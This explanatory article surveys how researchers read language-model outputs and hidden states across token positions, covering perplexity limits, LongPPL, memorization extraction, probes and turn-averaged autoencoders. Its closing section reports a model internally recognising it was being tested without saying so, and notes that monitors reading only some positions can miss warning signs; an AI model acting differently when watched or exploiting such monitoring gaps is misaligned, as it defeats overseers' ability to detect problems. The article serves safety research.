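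Averages are even less informative about very long texts. Johnston and Smith's tests showed that a model can lose distant details while its average surprisal barely changes. Suppose one token in 100 depends on something thousands of tokens earlier, and a model that can't use that earlier text has 3 nats more surprisal at each dependent token. Its average surprisal would rise by only 0.03 nats. *Can Perplexity Reflect Large Language Model's Ability in Long Text Understanding?* (2024) found that Llama 2, which can take in only 4,096 tokens, had a perplexity comparable to that of models built for much longer texts.

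Fang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *What Is Wrong with Perplexity for Long-Context Language Modeling?*, addressed this with LongPPL, a perplexity computed only over tokens that depend on distant text. Qiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Stop Long-Context Continual Pre-Training Too Early*, computed it as follows:

1. They ran a reference model, Llama-3.1-8B, on government reports of 32,000 tokens.
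2. They measured each token's surprisal twice, once with all the preceding text and once with only a nearby chunk of up to 4,000 tokens.
3. They kept a token if its surprisal was below 2 nats with the full text and more than 2 nats higher with the chunk.
4. They ran the model under test on the full reports and computed its perplexity on the kept tokens only.

A token is kept if the model gives it a probability above 0.135 with the full text and less than about a seventh of that probability with only the chunk. Across 109 training runs, LongPPL changed regularly with model size and the amount of training. A formula fitted to smaller models predicted the logarithm of LongPPL in a model more than three times as large, with an average error below 2%. Fang and colleagues report a correlation of −0.96 between LongPPL and scores on long-text benchmarks (negative because a lower perplexity is better).

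The choice of reference model limits LongPPL. If Llama-3.1-8B can't use a distant clue, LongPPL leaves out the token that depends on it, even if a better model could predict that token. LongPPL also treats all uses of context alike, so copying a name from page 1 counts as much as drawing a conclusion from that page.

### How an average hides a decisive token

Suppose a text says that Ann put her key in the drawer and later continues "The key is in the drawer". The table gives the probabilities that two made-up models assign to the last five tokens.

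| Token | Model A: probability | Model A: surprisal (nats) | Model B: probability | Model B: surprisal (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| key | 0.8 | 0.22 | 0.4 | 0.92 |
| is | 0.8 | 0.22 | 0.4 | 0.92 |
| in | 0.9 | 0.11 | 0.6 | 0.51 |
| the | 0.9 | 0.11 | 0.6 | 0.51 |
| drawer | 0.1 | 2.30 | 0.9 | 0.11 |
| Average | | 0.59 | | 0.59 |

The two averages are identical because each model gives the five tokens a combined probability of 0.05184. But only model B predicts the key's location correctly. If model A gives "vase" a probability of 0.85 at the last position, it will usually put the key in the wrong place. If model A gave "key" or "is" a slightly higher probability, it would have the better average and still get the location wrong.

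The problem gets worse in longer texts. In a text of 1,000 tokens, a surprisal of 2.30 nats at one position adds only 0.0023 to the average. In *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong*, Veličković, Barbero and colleagues (2026) prove that if a transformer can copy one endless string of 0s and 1s with complete certainty at every length, it copies other such strings wrongly, with an average surprisal that approaches zero as they get longer. The proof assumes greedy decoding and a type of position encoding that includes most of those in common use.

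They tested this on Gemma 3 4B with a row of zeros and the same row with a 1 at the end. As the rows grew, the model's probability for the final 1 fell sharply, while its average surprisals on the two rows moved closer together. The surprisal at the last position alone would reveal the error.

### What post-training changes, token by token

Comparing outputs position by position can also show where post-training has changed a model. In *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023) had a post-trained model answer 1,000 questions with greedy decoding. They then gave the base model the same questions and answers and checked how highly it ranked each token of the answer.

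When Llama 2 was compared with its chat version, 77.7% of the tokens in the chat version's answers were also the base model's first choice, and 92.2% were among its top three. Most of the rest were related to style or safety, such as "Thank", "However" and "cannot". The base model would also have chosen most of the tokens that stated facts. The differences were largest at the beginning of the answer. Lin and colleagues conclude that post-training mainly teaches a style and that the knowledge comes from the base model.

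But the base model was always given the post-trained model's answer up to that point. After an opening such as "Thank you for asking! The", it only has to continue in the same way. A small share of tokens can also make a large difference, since 7.8% of a 200-token answer is about 16 tokens, and any of them could change what follows. Ranks also don't show changes in confidence, because a token may rank first both before and after its probability rises from 0.4 to 0.99.

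*Sparse but Critical* (2026), a study from Alibaba, tested how much the changed positions matter after reinforcement learning on mathematics. It compared Qwen2.5-32B with two versions trained by different methods, on texts the trained versions had written. It measured the difference between the models' outputs with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which averages the KL divergences of two distributions from their midpoint. This is zero for identical distributions and at most 0.693 nats. The divergence was close to zero at more than 83% of positions for one version and more than 98% for the other.

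The researchers then swapped tokens while the models were writing. When they put a small fraction of the trained model's tokens into the base model's solutions, the base model gradually gained the accuracy that training had added. Putting a similarly small number of the base model's tokens into the trained model's solutions reduced its accuracy to the base model's level. So a change at few positions isn't necessarily superficial. Comparing outputs finds the positions that changed, but showing which of them matter takes an experiment like this.

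Supervised tuning of the same base model changed many more positions. *The Imitation Game* (2026) used Lin and colleagues' ranking method and also found that reinforcement learning shifted fewer tokens than supervised tuning did.

### Positions where the model is uncertain

A single model's outputs can also help identify important positions. The entropy of an output,

*H* = −Σ *p* ln *p*, summed over all tokens in the vocabulary,

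is the average surprisal to expect if the next token is drawn from the model's own probabilities. Unlike surprisal, it doesn't depend on which token actually follows. An even choice between two tokens has an entropy of 0.693 nats, while a choice between probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01 has only 0.056.

Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the 80/20 Rule*, measured the entropy of Qwen3-8B's outputs over more than a million tokens that it wrote while solving problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students. About half the outputs had an entropy below 0.01 nats, and only 20% were above 0.672. At the most uncertain positions, the model often wrote words that set the direction of the argument, such as "suppose", "since", "however" and "wait". At the least uncertain positions, it was mostly completing words, formulas or code.

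The team then used reinforcement learning to train models on only the 20% of tokens where the model was most uncertain. Compared with training on every token, this raised the AIME score of Qwen3-32B by 7.71 percentage points on the 2024 problems and 11.04 on the 2025 problems. Each year's AIME has only 30 problems, so a gain of 11 points means about three more problems solved. The gains were about 5 points for the 14-billion-parameter model, and the 8-billion-parameter model did about as well as with training on every token. Training on the other 80% of tokens gave much worse results.

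However, a position can have high entropy without being important. A model may give "so" and "thus" similar probabilities, and the argument could continue in the same way after either. Low-entropy positions can also matter. *Sparse but Critical* found that one of its two training methods also changed predictions where the base model had low entropy, while the more cautious method mainly changed high-entropy ones.

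### Whether a model has memorized a passage

Without generating any text, researchers can run the model once over a passage and use the chain rule to calculate the probability that sampling from the model's unmodified probabilities would reproduce the passage exactly. The table shows this probability for 50 tokens that follow a given prompt.

| Probability of each token | Chance of all 50 |
|---|---|
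| 0.99 | 60% |
| 0.9 | 0.5% |
| 0.5 | about 1 in 10¹⁵ |

In the second row, a researcher who generated one continuation would almost certainly conclude that the model can't reproduce the passage. Generating 100 continuations would give a 40% chance of getting it at least once.

Greedy decoding can reproduce passages that random drawing almost never would. Suppose a model gives each correct token in a 50-token passage a probability of 0.6. Each correct token is then the model's top choice, so greedy decoding reproduces the whole passage. Random drawing would do so about 8 times in a trillion.

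*Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2025) introduces a technique for measuring how much of a book a model has memorized, and applies it to 200 books and 14 open models. Most of the models had not memorized most of the books, in whole or in part. But Llama 3.1 70B had memorized some books entirely, including *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*. Given the first few words of that book, the model can write out almost all of it word for word when its tokens are chosen without randomness.

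The probability of an exact copy can understate what a model has memorized, because a copy with one comma missing counts as a failure, and a prompt that starts at a different place might make an exact copy more likely. The probability can also overstate memorization, because a model may give a passage a high probability without ever having seen it.

### Three reasons for low surprisal

A surprisal close to zero doesn't show why the token was easy to predict. The first paragraph of *Harry Potter* has examples of three possible reasons. The phrase "thank you very much" is common, so a model that had never seen the book could predict "much". The last piece of "Dursleys" is easy to copy once the name has appeared. A model that has memorized the book can also predict the name's first appearance, when there is nothing to copy. At the second appearance, either memory or copying could produce the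 same low surprisal.

To tell them apart, researchers have to change the text or the model and measure the surprisal again.

| Main reason for low surprisal | After removing earlier copies from the text | In a similar model that never trained on the text |
|---|---|---|
| Memory of the training text | stays low | rises |
| Copying from the context | rises | stays low |
| Ordinary predictability | stays low | stays low |

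LongPPL's comparison of long and short contexts is a version of the first test. Oh, Zhu and Schuler used the second test with models whose training data barely overlapped with the reading texts. In the first test, removing earlier text also removes information about the topic and style, and can remove the words that prompt a model to recall a passage. The second test ideally needs a second model that differs only in whether it trained on the text, and such a model rarely exists. Even a model that never trained on a famous book may have seen long quotations from it elsewhere.

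## Why do researchers mostly read one position, and what do they miss?

Studies of surprisal use the outputs across a whole text, but most research on how models work internally concentrates on one position, usually the last. No survey seems to have counted how often researchers choose each position, so the evidence comes from remarks in their papers. *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* (2025) says that almost all research on the mechanisms inside models uses tasks with a single-token answer, and *Beyond Tokens in Language Models* (Benito-Rodriguez, Nasufi and colleagues, 2025) says that such research focuses "almost exclusively" on single-token outputs. *Dynamical Systems Analysis Reveals Functional Regimes in Large Language Models* (2026) says that few researchers have systematically followed hidden states as a model writes.

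These remarks come from people proposing alternatives, who have a reason to stress the imbalance. Some researchers do read every position, but then merge the results. Steering, for example, changes a model's behavior by adding a vector to its hidden states. Agarwal (2026) reports in *PoolBench* that researchers typically compute this vector from either the final token or the mean of all tokens, without testing alternatives. Researchers therefore commonly reduce a text to one output or one vector, and reading the last position is the simplest way to do it.

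### Prompts that end just before the answer

Researchers often write a test prompt so that the next token is the answer. In "The capital of France is", the output at "is" shows whether the model can produce "Paris". The output at "capital" mostly predicts "of", a word the researcher has already written. That prediction helps measure how predictable the sentence is, but it doesn't show whether the model can name the capital.

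Single-token answers also make the results of experiments easier to measure. In patching, a researcher replaces part of the model's internal activity with activity from another prompt and checks how much the probability of "Paris" changes. For longer answers, *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* describes two measures. Next-token patching measures the effect on each token's prediction separately. Joint-token patching compares the probabilities of whole sequences, so it can detect changes in how the tokens depend on one another. But a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens allows about 2 × 10¹⁵ three-token answers, so researchers can't compare all their probabilities one by one.

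Another reason to choose the last position is that the causal mask prevents every other position from drawing on the whole text. In *Monkey Jump* (2026), probes trained to classify texts reached 82% to 90% accuracy at the last token, compared with 47% to 57% at the 30th token from the end. The probes may have done worse at the earlier position only because the words that mattered most for the classification came after it.

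However, the last position of a prompt may hold only what the model needs to predict the next token. *When Tokenization is Secretly Output Supervision* (2026) tested this with small four-layer models trained on addition. Some models wrote a three-digit result as a single token, and others wrote it one digit at a time, starting with the units. In the models that wrote the whole result at once, probes could read all three digits from the top layer's hidden state at "=". In the models that wrote separate digits, probes could read only the units digit, and their accuracy on the other two stayed near chance in every layer.

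A researcher who probed only "=" might conclude that the second kind of model never works out the hundreds digit, although it could do so at a later position. In Ma and Rui's rhyme experiments, a researcher who tested only the line break could also miss that some models depend on the last word of the first line instead.

### Getting and reading the other outputs

Anyone with a model's weights can get every output from one pass, though keeping the full lists takes a lot of memory. Programs that generate text usually return less. vLLM, for example, returns the log-probabilities of prompt tokens only if users turn on `prompt_logprobs`. This setting conflicts with reusing a cache between conversations, because vLLM has to process the shared part of the prompt again to get the outputs there.

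Commercial interfaces can be more restrictive. OpenAI's original Completions interface could return the prompt with a log-probability for each token. Its later Chat Completions interface returns log-probabilities only for tokens that the model writes, with a limited number of alternatives at each position. That is enough to find the surprisal of a token the model wrote, but not the exact entropy, which requires the whole distribution. Researchers who want the surprisal of an existing text therefore often need an open model.

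The amount of data is a problem mainly for hidden states. A 10,000-token transcript has at most 10,000 surprisals, which fit in one chart. Each hidden state has thousands of numbers, so researchers often use a sparse autoencoder to break it into features. Der, Kamath and Thompson (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, report that even a short transcript can produce thousands to millions of feature activations. With 128 active features per token in each of four layers, a 250-token transcript produces 128,000 activations, many of which concern syntax or particular words.

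Even when researchers have a value for every position, they have no agreed method for combining them into one statement about the text. The chain rule combines next-token probabilities into the probability of the whole text, but that probability doesn't show whether the text is polite, deceptive or true. To answer such questions, researchers have to choose how much weight to give each position.

### Three ways to choose positions

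Dimofte, Bau and colleagues (2026), in *Model Internals Speak Volumes*, divide the usual choices into three groups:

- A fixed place, such as the last token of the prompt or the end of the model's reasoning.
- A place tied to the property under study, such as the last token of a name or the tokens that state the exact answer.
- A combination of many positions, using an average, a maximum or learned weights.

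Each choice of position assumes something about where the model stores the information. Dimofte and colleagues cite evidence that models partly summarize sentiment at punctuation marks, so a researcher who reads only the outputs at emotional words such as "awful" could miss some of it.

Combining scores from many positions avoids having to guess which one to read, but the result depends on how they are combined. Suppose a probe for threats gives a score of 0.9 at five tokens of a 400-token message and 0.1 at the other 395. The mean is 0.11, which hides the threat, while the maximum is 0.9. But the maximum would also be 0.9 for a harmless message with one misleading word. *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* (2026) describes the same trade-off and reports that no single method worked best throughout. The last token worked best for detecting environmental content, while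 the maximum worked best for social and governance topics.

An attention probe learns the weights. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) describes the method, which can be written as

weight(*t*) = exp(*q* · *h*ₜ) / Σ exp(*q* · *h*ᵣ), with the sum running over all positions *r*

score = *w* · Σ weight(*t*) *h*ₜ + *b*

Here *h*ₜ is the hidden state at position *t*, and *q*, *w* and *b* are learned. The vector *q* determines how much each position counts, and *w* determines what the probe detects in the weighted average. If *q* strongly favors the last position, the result is an ordinary last-token probe. This kind of probe can therefore represent either strategy, but it needs labeled examples to learn which one works.

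The largest of these comparisons, Agarwal's benchmark, tested 19 pooling rules, or ways of turning the hidden states of a passage into one vector. It used three models, 17 properties such as academic tone, politeness and hedging, and passages mostly 300 to 500 tokens long. A linear probe then classified passages as having or lacking each property. The score is the chance that the probe ranks a random passage with the property above a random one without it, so guessing gives 0.5.

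The last token scored 0.764 on average, and the best rule, which Agarwal calls hierarchical pooling, scored 0.780. The difference looks small partly because every rule scored close to 1 on six easy properties. On six properties of medium difficulty, the best rule beat the last token by 0.042 to 0.113. The last token was also less reliable. Its average score varied by 0.026 between models, compared with less than 0.009 for a plain mean.

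One likely reason is that the passages didn't end with a question about the property. After "Is this message polite? Answer:", the next token depends on politeness, so gathering the evidence there helps the model predict it. At the end of an ordinary passage, the next token may depend on something else. BERT, by contrast, is trained with a special token whose hidden state is meant to represent the whole input.

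Changing the pooling rule doesn't always help. Properties such as contrast and causation were hard to detect with any pooling rule, and the method for constructing a direction affected the score much more than pooling did (0.15 versus 0.016). *Rhetorical Questions in LLM Representations* (2026) compared the last token with averages over the last five or ten tokens and over the question alone. On one dataset, these averages often matched or slightly beat the last token in the middle layers, but on another they often did worse.

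### Finding positions with the Jacobian lens

Researchers could train a probe at every position and keep the best, but this needs many probes and labels. Dimofte and colleagues tested a cheaper method that uses the Jacobian lens to find promising positions before any probe is trained. They call the measure loudness:

loudness(*h*) = ln Σ J-lens(*h*)ᵥ, with the sum running over all tokens *v* in a chosen word list

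For movement, the list includes words such as "left", "up" and "horizontal", their translations, and arrows. If the lens gives these tokens a combined probability of 0.3, the loudness is ln 0.3, or −1.20. A higher value means the lens gives the topic more probability at that position, regardless of which tokens receive it.

They tested the method on two models, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, that had to move through small grid mazes. At each step the model wrote out its reasoning and then answered up, down, left or right. The experiment went as follows:

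1. They calculated the loudness of every position in the reasoning (a random 20% of positions for Qwen, which wrote much longer chains) and picked the layer with the highest average.
2. In each chain of reasoning, they selected the loudest positions in that layer, 20 for GPT-OSS and 60 for Qwen. They also selected equal numbers with the logit lens and at random.
3. They cut the reasoning off at a position and forced the model to answer at once. The answer served as the label for that position, so the label could change as the reasoning went on.
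4. They trained probes to predict this answer from the hidden state at the same position, and tested them on chains that the probes hadn't seen.

The table gives the accuracy of linear probes, averaged over the four directions so that guessing scores 0.25.

| Model | Probe trained at | Tested at loudest positions | Tested at logit lens's choices | Tested at random positions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
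| GPT-OSS-20B | random positions | 0.751 | 0.698 | 0.655 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | loudest positions | 0.800 | 0.689 | 0.609 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | random positions | 0.432 | 0.421 | 0.347 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | loudest positions | 0.503 | 0.430 | 0.320 |

The probes trained at random positions give the clearest evidence, because their training data wasn't selected by loudness. They were still most accurate at the loudest positions, where the coming move was evidently easier to read. Training probes at loud positions made them more accurate at those positions but less accurate at random ones.

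A probe could do well just by recognizing "left" when the model writes it, so the team removed all the direction words and the two tokens on either side of each. Accuracy still rose with loudness. Many of the loudest remaining tokens were commas, brackets and digits in coordinates. At the comma in "From (7, 1)", the lens gave direction words a combined probability of about 0.89, although the text there contained no direction word.

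Loudness for words about the grid's contents did not predict how well the probes could read the move, so the measure does more than find positions that are informative about everything. The measure also predicted probe accuracy when the label came from the maze instead of the model's own answer. In GPT-OSS, linear probes trained at loud positions identified whether the goal was to the left or right with an accuracy of 0.60 in the quietest tenth of positions and 0.91 in the loudest tenth. But the goal's side often determines the next move, so this test doesn't fully separate knowledge of the maze from a plan.

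The lens alone was not enough to identify the move. When the team took the highest-ranked of the four directions as its answer, accuracy was 0.266 for GPT-OSS and 0.332 for Qwen. In the middle layers of GPT-OSS, the lens ranked "down" highest of the four at 73% to 88% of positions. Loudness shows where information about direction is present, but extracting the direction requires a trained probe.

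The team also compared the loudest position in each sentence of GPT-OSS's reasoning with the sentence's final punctuation mark. A linear probe trained at random positions scored 0.570 at the loudest positions and 0.518 at the punctuation. But a probe trained at punctuation scored 0.580 there and 0.489 at the loudest positions. The model may store the move in a different form at punctuation marks, so a probe's low score at a kind of position it wasn't trained on doesn't prove the information is missing there.

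Loudness was less useful for choosing a layer than for choosing positions. In GPT-OSS, selecting by loudness gave layer 15, where a probe scored 0.800, but layer 17 was slightly better at 0.818. Choosing a middle layer would have worked about as well. Choosing loud positions instead of random ones made a larger difference, 0.12 to 0.16, in every layer.

The method has worked for only one kind of information, in one environment. A second experiment, on the contents of grid squares, was inconclusive because linear probes could barely read them anywhere. The paper suggests that the model has little need to represent the whole maze at every token because it can attend back to the prompt. The Qwen results come from only 52 test chains. Because loudness depends on a word list, it is hard to apply to a property that no short list of words describes.

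### Averaging over a turn

Turn averaging gives up the search for one informative position and describes a whole message at once. In *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026), Der and colleagues took the mean of the hidden states in each turn of a conversation,

*h̄* = (*h*₁ + *h*₂ + … + *h*ₙ) / *n*,

and trained a sparse autoencoder to reconstruct it. They used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and about 1.58 million turns from real conversations. A turn then has about 128 active features, however long it is, while an ordinary sparse autoencoder gives about 128 for every token.

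In one example, an assistant wrongly states that the highest number below 100 without the digit 9 is 95. The ordinary features concerned digits and arithmetic, while the turn-averaged ones included "Incorrect answers to digit-exclusion number puzzles". No single token in the reply is incorrect, so the error is a property of the whole turn. The team chose such examples by hand to illustrate the contrast, but it also ran larger tests on 2,000 turns that the autoencoders hadn't seen in training.

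| Test, judged by Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Ordinary features | Turn-averaged features |
|---|---|---|
| Match a list of features to the right text out of ten | 95.0% | 73.9% |
| Share of comparisons in which the judge found the list more complete | 20.3% | 79.7% |

For the ordinary features, these figures use each feature's strongest activation anywhere in the turn. Rare words make a text easy to identify, so these features do best on the matching test. In the other test, the judge compared each list with a summary of the text's content, form, voice and function, which favors broad descriptions. Turn-averaged features also came first on a measure that used the similarity between feature descriptions and the summary instead of an AI judge.

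Averaging removes whatever varies from token to token. When the team used the turn-averaged autoencoder to reconstruct individual hidden states, its squared error was 1.8 times that of guessing zero for every number. The mean also doesn't record which position contributed what, so it may show that a reply contains both a refusal and dangerous instructions, but not which came first.

Der and colleagues tried to keep both levels by training one autoencoder on two goals. Half of its features had to reconstruct the mean, and all of them together had to reconstruct each token's hidden state. This autoencoder came close to the specialized ones on both tasks. But when the team ran it on individual tokens and added up the features over a turn, the resulting feature lists described the turn less completely than the turn-averaged lists did.

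Turn averages also make it easier to trace how one part of a conversation affects another. The team built graphs in which each node is a feature and each link estimates one feature's effect on another. For a ten-turn conversation of 250 tokens, a graph covering four layers would have about 5,000 possible nodes with turn averages and 128,000 with ordinary features. In a real 14-turn conversation, the model first refused a user's requests, then complied and finally broke down into repetitive text. In the turn-averaged graph, the repetition traced back to a feature for prompts that try to override safety rules, while in the graph built from ordinary features it traced back to "chemical compound names" and "JSON".

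The team tested the links by changing one feature and measuring the effect on another. The links in the turn-averaged graphs predicted the size of these effects, but less accurately than those in the ordinary graphs. The turn-averaged graphs therefore give a shorter but less precise explanation.

### Recognizing a paragraph's genre

Benito-Rodriguez and colleagues used a smaller unit, roughly a paragraph. They had a version of Mistral-7B write texts from 669 prompts. GPT-4 Turbo then divided the texts into chunks and labeled each as instructional, explanatory, speech, narrative or code. People reviewed the labels and removed mistaken ones. The team ran the chunks through Mistral-7B, averaged the hidden states over each chunk and trained simple classifiers to predict the label from these averages.

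The best classifier had a macro F1 score of 0.98 on these chunks. This measure combines missed cases with false alarms and gives each category equal weight. On a collection of web texts with eight broader and less distinct categories, the best score was 0.71. Scores improved in deeper layers and were consistently higher than with hidden states from a model with random weights, so training had made genre easier to read from the average.

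The classifiers recognized the genre of text that the model had already read, which a person could often do from the words alone. The authors suggest using similar probes to predict which kind of text a model is about to write, but the experiment doesn't test this. A chunk's average also doesn't show where the genre changes within the chunk, for example when an explanation turns into instructions.

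### Monitoring models in use

Which positions researchers read is becoming a practical safety question. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's researchers worry a model's written reasoning will reveal fewer problems as models do more reasoning without writing it down. The company's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning. Anthropic already runs production monitors based on tools that translate a model's internal activity into text, but Lindsey's team doesn't consider them reliable enough to be the main line of defense.

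A natural language autoencoder describes a model's internal activity in words. During an audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used one to find cases where the model's internal activity indicated that it was being tested, although the model never mentioned this in its text. Describing every position in a long transcript would take far more computation than writing the transcript did, but a monitor that reads only some positions can miss a warning sign at the others. A probe needs less computation and can run at every position, but it can find only what its developers trained it to detect.
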